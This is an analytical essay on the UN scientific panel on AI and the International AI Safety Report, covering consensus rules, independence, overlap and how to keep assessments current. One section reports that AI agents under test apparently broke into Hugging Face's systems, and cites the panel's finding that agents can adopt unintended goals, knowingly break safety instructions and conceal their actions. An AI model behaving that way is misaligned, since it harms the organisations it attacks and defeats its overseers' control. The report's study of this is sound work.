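The report represents a "broad consensus", and "no member is expected to endorse every single point". This rule is much looser than the consensus rule in a UN group of governmental experts, and it probably helped 40 people from very different fields finish in four months. But readers cannot tell from this wording whether two members or fifteen disagreed with a finding. The ozone treaty's technology panel handles this better because it has to print minority views.

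The panel plans further briefs on subjects such as child safety, the environment and whether governance instruments work. Its first comprehensive report is due in 2027.

### A brief about one incident

Its first brief was on a subject that was not on the July list. That month, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The panel published its analysis on 21 September, before final editing, so that world leaders gathering in New York for the General Assembly would have it.

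The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a press release, summarises the brief. Bengio explained that researchers had long warned about three conditions occurring together: an AI system has a goal its developers did not intend, is capable enough to pursue it, and is in surroundings that allow it to do so. In July all three occurred together outside a laboratory. The panel's immediate conclusion was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. It was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they are doing. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control.

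Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) sharply criticized the brief in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, arguing that the panel had treated a company's negligence as a technical mystery. In their view, the agents did what OpenAI had built them to do, because they had a fixed goal, no legitimate way to reach it and weak rules. The remedy would then be to hold companies liable for the damage. Dignum does not oppose the whole idea of a panel, having sat on the advisory body that proposed it.

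Tucker and colleagues also object to the brief's language. The brief states that agents "willingly took the risk" of getting no reward to benefit the group, which attributes a motive to software. A disclaimer in the brief says that words such as "goal" and "try" are only shorthand for observable behaviour. Tucker and colleagues reply, with some justification, that other passages go well beyond shorthand.

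Tucker and colleagues' main argument is less convincing, because a company can be careless and also have trained a model badly. Even if a court made OpenAI pay for the break-in, engineers would still need to know why the agents attacked Hugging Face. The panel did discuss civil liability, and noted that it is hard to prove what caused the harm or decide what counts as reasonable care. Still, Tucker and colleagues are right that emphasis matters, because ministers may fund research if they read mostly about misaligned agents and change the law if they read mostly about negligence.

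### Who has used the work?

Both bodies have produced results. The UN had announced an "inaugural annual report" for July 2026. Its panel delivered a preliminary report instead, but the 58-page document contains substantive findings.

It is harder to say how much was new. The Safety Report's most useful contribution may be what it calls the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may lock in measures that do not work, but those that wait for proof may leave people exposed to serious harm. The UN panel adopted this idea and cited the Safety Report for it. On the most advanced systems, the panel's preliminary report adds little to what Bengio and colleagues had published in February. It goes further on languages and poorer countries, and in its list of gaps.

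The Safety Report has had some influence on policy, mostly through the people who worked on it. Researchers found a similar pattern in environmental assessments. Rishi Bommasani and Scott Singer, two of the Safety Report's writers, were also lead writers of a 2025 report for California's governor. State legislators drew on that report for a law that makes large AI developers publish their safety frameworks. Bengio and Marietje Schaake, one of his senior advisers, chaired working groups that drafted the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Both governments could have found these experts without the Safety Report, so it deserves only part of the credit.

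Official promotion is weaker evidence. The Australian government's *International AI safety report 2025* (2025) introduces the first report on a ministry's website and names the Australians who contributed. This shows that officials know about the report, but not that they changed anything because of it.

The UN panel has a formal audience, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which meets yearly for up to two days. Governments, companies, researchers and campaigners attend. Delegations had only five days to read the report before the first full meeting, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The Dialogue cannot regulate, and its co-chairs write a summary that governments do not negotiate.

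In July, the co-chair of one session said that the world "does not need more AI principles" but a common way to prove that people are implementing them, according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations. Her remark fits the panel's finding that governance instruments rarely measure their effects, but she may well have held this view before reading the report.

Governments are more likely to formally adopt the panel's conclusions at the next Dialogue, in New York in 2027. Its co-chairs must consult governments on "common understandings" about priorities for international AI governance, and these will feed into the Assembly's review. If governments adopt some of the panel's conclusions there, the panel will clearly pass the third test.

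Guterres has made the most use of the report so far. At the launch he told governments "do not wait", according to UN News' *‘The science is here’*. On 23 November 2026 he called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. The panel's findings support his case, but he chose its members and had wanted stronger international governance of AI long before the panel existed. His appeal would count as uptake by governments only if they acted on it, and by early December they had had less than two weeks to do so.

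There is no good evidence yet that either body has changed how companies behave. Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. But 16 companies had already promised at the Seoul summit in May 2024 to publish such frameworks. The interim report came out only four days before that promise, so the companies must have negotiated it before the report was published.

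### Two reports with one chair

The most obvious criticism of the two bodies is that they overlap. Besides Bengio, the computer scientists Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf sit on the UN panel and are senior advisers to the Safety Report. Both bodies summarise AI research for policymakers once a year, and neither recommends policies.

The UN defends the panel as the first global scientific body devoted to AI, in contrast to "one-off reports or time-limited initiatives". That contrast does not apply to the Safety Report, which has appeared regularly since 2024. A better defence is that the panel and the report have different audiences. All 193 UN members can question the panel's co-chairs in the General Assembly, while most have no adviser on the Safety Report.

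Before the UN panel existed, the Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, argued for two reports. It wanted the narrower report, on advanced AI, to be hosted permanently outside the UN, because having one organisation lead both might compromise that report's speed, focus and independence. It suggested the OECD, the International Science Council or the network of government AI safety institutes as possible hosts.

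The Safety Report's narrower scope in 2026 was an attempt at this kind of division. The UN panel then chose loss of control for its first brief, which is clearly within the Safety Report's scope. Some duplication would be useful if the two groups checked each other's conclusions. But the same person leads both groups and one cites the other, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent groups would be.

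### Independence from governments and companies

Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, raises a different concern in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. He recalls that these countries wanted governments to have some say in running the panel and more say in nominating its experts. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. The two sides could not agree on detailed rules, so they passed a vague resolution that did not explain how the panel would set its working methods.

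Oweke also notes that four of the 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology companies. Members must disclose their interests, but the resolution does not specify who decides whether a member has a conflict or what happens if one does. The UN panel could adopt voting rules like those of the ozone treaty's technology panel without new permission from governments.

In *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, Ahmed (2026) alleges that the panel has close links to donors who financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Such links would not prove that anyone influenced the findings. The September brief was not flattering to OpenAI, although Tucker and colleagues would answer that frightening stories about powerful agents also advertise the product. Clear rules on conflicts of interest would still help, because suspicion about donors can damage the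 panel's credibility even if its findings are sound.

### Too broad, and too cautious?

The preliminary report, produced in about four months, covers seven areas, from agriculture to children's toys. Many subjects get only a few sentences. An official deciding whether to allow chatbots in mental health care will find the main warnings and a long list of studies, but little help in weighing them.

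Some of this breadth was unavoidable, since the resolution required the panel to cover opportunities, risks and impacts. The breadth also has a political purpose. When the Assembly appointed the members, China urged the panel to treat help for countries that lack expertise as a "core issue", and Iran said the panel must listen to developing countries. A report devoted to rogue agents would have left out much of what these governments care about. The Safety Report can concentrate on the most advanced systems because it does not have to satisfy the whole UN.

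Critics disagree about whether the panels are too cautious. Neither panel is allowed to recommend a policy, which frustrates readers who think the evidence already calls for one. The co-chairs speak more freely outside the report. In a press release from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), Ressa said that the risks "to societies, to security, and to our species" are too high. The report says only that weak risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes".

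The September brief noted that experts disagree about human extinction and that nobody has a reliable estimate of its likelihood. Tucker and colleagues think even this kind of language goes too far, because they see it as a way to justify concern about a contested scenario while appearing neutral. But a panel that has to summarise the research can hardly leave out a disagreement this large. The panel could do more to explain what each side's estimate depends on, so that readers can judge for themselves.

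### Models that outsiders cannot see

Companies know things about their own systems that no panel can learn from published research. The preliminary report says that leading developers have begun to restrict the release of models that exceed their internal risk thresholds. Governments most need to understand these models, but outside researchers can study them only if the developer agrees. Neither the UN panel nor the Safety Report can require a company to open a model for testing or hand over its internal results.

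The chemical weapons scientists had a similar problem with Novichok. The AI panels are better off in some ways, because companies publish a lot about their models and sometimes let outsiders test them. METR, an independent evaluator, had already investigated the Hugging Face incident, and the panel could use its work. Company reviewers can also correct errors in the Safety Report's drafts. But companies choose what to disclose and have little reason to point out a danger the writers have missed.

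Putting more company employees on the panel would not solve this. They would know more, but they could not share trade secrets with the other members, and their presence would add to doubts about the panel's independence. Britain's AI Security Institute tests some models before release and helps run the Safety Report's secretariat. But the report's writers do not have the same access, and any confidential results would have to stay out of a public document.

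A government could close part of the gap by requiring developers to give accredited outsiders access and let them publish their main findings. The panels could then include those findings in their assessments. The UN panel has described the institutions for independent testing as "embryonic", but its mandate leaves it little room to go further and recommend them.

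## How can a panel on AI keep its reports current?

AI would keep changing while a panel writes its report, even if the panel had better access to company data. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites a study that makes it possible to estimate how quickly a report becomes outdated. METR, the evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, measures the length of the software tasks that AI agents can complete by how long a human expert would need to do them. For the best systems, that length has been doubling every four to seven months.

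A quantity that doubles every *d* months grows by a factor of 2 to the power *t*/*d* in *t* months. The table applies this formula to the delays mentioned so far in evidence reaching readers.

| Time that passes | If doubling takes 7 months | If doubling takes 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months, about the gap between the Safety Report's cut-off and its publication | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
| 6 months, the same gap at the IPCC | 1.8 times | 2.8 times |
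| 12 months, a yearly report | 3.3 times | 8 times |
| 6.5 years, roughly a recent IPCC cycle | 2,300 times | 740,000 times |

These factors are an illustration, not a forecast. They extrapolate a single measure, which covers well-specified software tasks but not the missing information and unclear goals of ordinary work. The last row is also far beyond anything METR could test. In 2025 the best systems succeeded half of the time on tasks of about two and a half hours. Multiplying that length by 2,300 gives a task of about three years, and multiplying it by 740,000 gives more than 900 years. Even so, the table shows why an AI panel cannot copy the IPCC's interval, since a reader can make allowances for a report that is off by a factor of three but not for one that is off by a factor of thousands.

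Even the doubling time has gone out of date. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) put it at roughly seven months in February. Five months later, the UN panel published a chart showing a doubling time of 4.6 months since October 2024. The February figure implies that the length of tasks triples in a year, while the newer one implies that it grows sixfold.

### The o3 note

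Work on the first full Safety Report ended on 5 December 2024, about eight weeks before the UK government published it. In those weeks OpenAI announced test results for a new model, o3, which did much better than any earlier model on some of the hardest tests of programming, abstract reasoning and science. Bengio wrote that on one of these tests o3 had achieved a breakthrough that many experts, himself included, had until recently thought out of reach.

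It was too late to rewrite the report, so Bengio, its chair, put a signed note at the front. He told readers to keep in mind that AI had gained capabilities since the experts wrote the risk assessments. The note was honest and quick, but Bengio could not specify which assessments had changed or by how much, because nobody outside OpenAI knew how o3 performed on real work. The note also came from him alone, while the rest of the report had been through outside review.

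The list of companies thanked for reviewing that report includes Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta but not OpenAI. OpenAI did review the 2026 edition. The writers of the earlier report had no OpenAI reviewer to ask about unpublished results, though such a reviewer might not have revealed them.

Progress did not slow afterwards. Bengio and colleagues reported in October 2025 that the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from more than 100 fields, had risen from about 5 to about 25 per cent since the start of the year. Between January and August, the length of task that the best systems completed half of the time rose from about 40 minutes to over two hours. This tripling in seven months is close to the faster of the two rates in the table.

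### Checking the 2026 reports against events

In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues published a table of tasks that most experts agreed AI could not do. One was solving maths and science problems "that require novel insight". That entry was out of date about three months later, in May, when an unreleased OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (May 2026).

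The February report also included a forecast for FrontierMath, a set of unpublished problems written by mathematicians. Experts gave even odds that AI would solve 75 per cent of the undergraduate-level problems by 2030. In July the UN panel reported a best score of 88 per cent on FrontierMath. The two figures may not cover the same problems, but AI seems to have passed the 75 per cent mark within months of the forecast's publication.

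The February report correctly said that nobody had reported a fully autonomous cyberattack. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone telling them to.

A fourth statement has aged less obviously. The February table listed "independently executing multi-day projects" among the things AI could not do. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), the programmer Jarred Sumner described how Claude, Anthropic's model, translated about 535,000 lines of code into another programming language in 11 days, with one engineer supervising. Because an engineer supervised the work, this does not strictly contradict the table, but an official who had read the table would probably not have expected it.

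The July report is newer, but one of its figures has already changed. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cited a finding that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 had fallen by roughly 15 per cent, in relative terms, in the occupations most exposed to AI. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen had produced that estimate, and their *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young* (August 2026) put the gap at 19 per cent. The panel's broader conclusion, that the effects differ between countries and that their overall pattern is still unclear, did not depend on the exact number.

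Other findings have held up well. In February, Bengio and colleagues described an "evaluation gap", meaning that a model's test scores do not reliably predict how useful or dangerous it will be in practice. The panel made a similar point in July and added that AI companies largely design the safety tests for their own models. The gap was still there in November, when the research group Epoch AI graded two leading models on tasks from its own work. The models roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks, but one scored 17 points below the other on these tasks (Epoch AI, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, November 2026).

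The finding that access to AI is uneven has also held, though the usage figures have changed. In the February report, leading AI systems had at least 700 million weekly users, and in the July report they had more than a billion. Both reports found that poorer regions were far behind. According to the February report, more than half the population used AI in some countries, but the share was probably below 10 per cent across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

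A statement about what AI cannot do may hold only until the next model comes out. Findings about weak testing and uneven access last longer, because these problems depend on money, incentives and institutions, which take years to change. A panel can therefore publish those findings in a slow, careful report with little risk that they will be out of date, but it should expect to keep revising its statements about what AI cannot do.

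### Proposals for an "IPCC for AI"

The people who first proposed an international AI panel were mostly concerned with authority. A few days before the Bletchley summit, Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues set out principles for an IPCC-inspired body in *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (2023). Their group included Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google. A few months earlier, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) had suggested a Commission on Frontier AI, with the IPCC and the ozone treaty's scientific panel among its possible models.

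*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) proposes that NeurIPS, one of the largest AI research conferences, build this consensus. The paper attributes the IPCC's credibility to governments helping to choose the experts and set the scope while the scientists stay independent. It gives the IPCC's reporting interval as five years, but the IPCC has produced six reports in 37 years, or about one every six years, and the most recent cycle took more than seven. NeurIPS meets every year, which would suit AI better, though it would have to build links with governments like those the IPCC has.

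Participants at a workshop on measuring AI risk were more doubtful. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports that they liked how the IPCC combines many independent models into one assessment. But they noted that its consensus rule exposes it to pressure from governments that prefer low estimates of risk, and that its reports have tended to understate the pace of climate change. They expected an AI panel to face similar pressure, since AI companies have strong commercial reasons to give low estimates of their systems' risks.

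This kind of caution would do more damage in AI, because a report whose estimates are too low at publication falls further behind as the technology advances. The FrontierMath forecast suggests that experts can underestimate progress even when no government edits their text.

*Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) presents the UN panel's design as a balance between rigour and legitimacy. Both slow its reports, because checking a text and consulting 193 governments take time.

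### Short updates and briefs on events

The simplest way to keep reports current is to publish short updates between full reports. The Safety Report's first Key Update covered capabilities and their implications for risk, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *First key update* (2025). The second, from the UK government, covered ways of managing risk. Each updated one part of the full report. Earlier bodies have had good results with shorter reports, notably the second cyber OEWG's annual reports and the IPCC's report on 1.5°C.

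However, an update does not remove the old text. The American law of 2020 still uses the OECD's first definition of AI, and anyone who downloads the January 2025 Safety Report still gets the January assessments. Each update would be more useful if it listed the statements in the last full report that no longer hold. This would sometimes be embarrassing, but it would save officials from comparing two documents line by line.

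A panel can also respond to an event, as the UN panel did with its September brief on the Hugging Face break-in and the WHO's genome editing committee did with its early advice. Both groups could be quick because they had a specific question to answer.

Events are a poor guide to what matters most, though. A break-in at a well-known company attracts attention at once, while a bad translation in an Eritrean clinic probably does not. A panel that mostly follows the news will neglect slow problems, so it needs to reserve some time for the briefs it has already planned, such as the one on child safety.

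### A permanent staff

The best argument for a permanent secretariat is that someone has to notice when a published statement has become wrong, and part-time members may not. The ozone panel's correction of its HCFC projection shows the value of keeping a panel in existence after it reports.

The IPCC's budget crisis showed that formal permanence is not enough. The Safety Report's arrangements are even more fragile. When the UK government (2025) promised to continue the report's secretariat, it confirmed Bengio as chair only for that year. Staff who are unsure of their jobs next year are badly placed to maintain a long-term record.

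### Separate tracks for fast and slow questions

The Carnegie Endowment proposed two reports. The UN's would have taken several years, with deep involvement from member states, while the one on advanced AI would have come out every year. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of such proposals, also mentions a suggestion that the AI safety institutes of different countries should report jointly once or twice a year.

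The check of the 2026 reports supports this kind of split. Findings about languages, access and weak testing would have stayed current through a cycle of two or three years, giving governments time to discuss them, but findings about what models can do would have gone out of date. The ozone treaty's standing panels and temporary task forces divide their work in a similar way.

The General Assembly did not follow Carnegie's plan and told the UN panel to report annually on opportunities, risks and impacts together. The panel could still get part of the plan's benefit by examining some slow subjects in depth each year, say a different third of them, and giving the rest a page. But fast and slow subjects affect each other. How many jobs AI will replace depends partly on how capable it becomes, so a slow chapter on employment would need regular corrections based on the fast track's findings.

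### Recording disagreement

Consensus takes time and can hide what a reader most needs to know. Including minority views in the report, as the ozone panel does, is a better model than the separate chair's summary that the first cyber OEWG used, because the reader sees the objection next to the finding.

The case is stronger for AI because so much of the disagreement is about the future. Bengio and colleagues describe a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that six years' worth of AI progress could soon happen in two. Specialists in forecasting AI put it at 20 per cent, while skilled general forecasters put it at 8 per cent. A panel writing a consensus sentence would probably have said that such an acceleration is possible but uncertain, which is true but of little use. With the two numbers, readers can see how far apart the groups are and check later which was closer.

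The same report includes four OECD scenarios for 2030, ranging from stalled progress to AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Scenarios stay useful longer than a single prediction because readers can see which one events are following. But these cover so wide a range that hardly any outcome could prove the set wrong, and a minister still has to decide which to prepare for. Attaching probabilities to the scenarios would help, even if the experts disagreed about them.

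### Publishing before a decision

An up-to-date report can still arrive after the decision it was meant to inform, which is the risk in the IPCC's timetable dispute. Readers also need time to study a report, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gave delegations in Geneva only five days.

Publishing one month earlier would make the evidence on software tasks only 1.1 to 1.2 times as old. That is a small drawback compared with the benefit of giving governments time to read a report, ask their own experts about it and arrive with instructions. A panel could then cover the final month's developments in a short note, much as Bengio did with o3.

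Annual meetings still leave a long gap. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026) proposes keeping the yearly AI summit and adding smaller meetings in between, where ministers and technical experts would discuss new developments and check progress on earlier promises. These would give the shorter updates an audience with some power to act on them. They would also give the writers another deadline. Deadlines get texts finished, but in the UN negotiations they mostly did so by forcing out whatever was in dispute.

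### Information from companies

Every remedy so far speeds up what happens after evidence becomes public, but with the most advanced models, much of the delay comes earlier, while the evidence is still inside a company. The UN panel notes that even government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. Bengio and colleagues add that outsiders know least about the models that companies use only internally, which may be the most capable.

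*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* suggests an information sharing and analysis centre, a neutral body through which companies would quickly exchange reports about risks. A panel could draw on such a centre without negotiating with each company. But industry would lead the centre, and as in any voluntary scheme, companies would be least likely to share the most damaging information.

Closer ties with companies would also add to doubts about the panel's independence. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argue in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the July report leaves open how that independence is "understood, secured and demonstrated". The panel should settle its conflict-of-interest rules before it asks for confidential data.

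### What speed costs

Fast reports get less checking, and the UN panel's preliminary report contains an error that another round of review would probably have caught. The executive summary states that over 60 per cent of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945. The chapter on the economy gives the figure as roughly 60 per cent, compared with 1940, and only for the United States. This error does little harm, but a similar one in a passage on biological weapons could be serious.

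Countries without their own experts are the most exposed to such errors. Tech Policy Press' *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* warns that the panel's account could become the only frame of reference for countries that do no AI research. Officials in a small ministry may have to take on trust a claim that American or Chinese officials could check with in-house specialists.

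Governments are also less committed to faster reports, because they have no time to approve them line by line. An AI panel might get that commitment for a few findings produced more slowly, if governments adopted them at the yearly Dialogue. Its faster findings would rely on the experts' reputation.

Keeping a panel's reports current takes a lot of its members' time. The UN panel averaged three to four online meetings a week before its preliminary report, although probably not every member attended each one. People with full-time jobs cannot keep that up for a three-year term, and those with heavy teaching loads or poor internet connections are likely to drop out first. A faster schedule also makes it harder for poorer countries to participate. *Understanding lessons from the IPCC to inform AMR panel* (2025), written to help design a panel on drug-resistant infections, treats their participation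 as one of the two main lessons from the IPCC.

AI might take over some of the work. *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (2026) describes a trial in which 13 climate scientists, many with experience of leading IPCC reports, used an AI assistant to write a ten-page assessment of whether a major system of Atlantic Ocean currents is stable. They spent 46 hours and 36 minutes in total, working in phases over five weeks. About 11 per cent of that time went on the outline, mostly on people discussing how to structure the report.

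This is a promising result for volunteers with little time, but the trial left out much of what slows real assessments. All 13 scientists were writers, with no separate group of reviewers, and no government had to approve the text. A panel on AI would also have the problem of using a company's product to help judge that company's products. It could reduce this problem by using models from several developers and limiting them to tasks a person can check, such as searching the literature and flagging statements in old reports that newer evidence contradicts.
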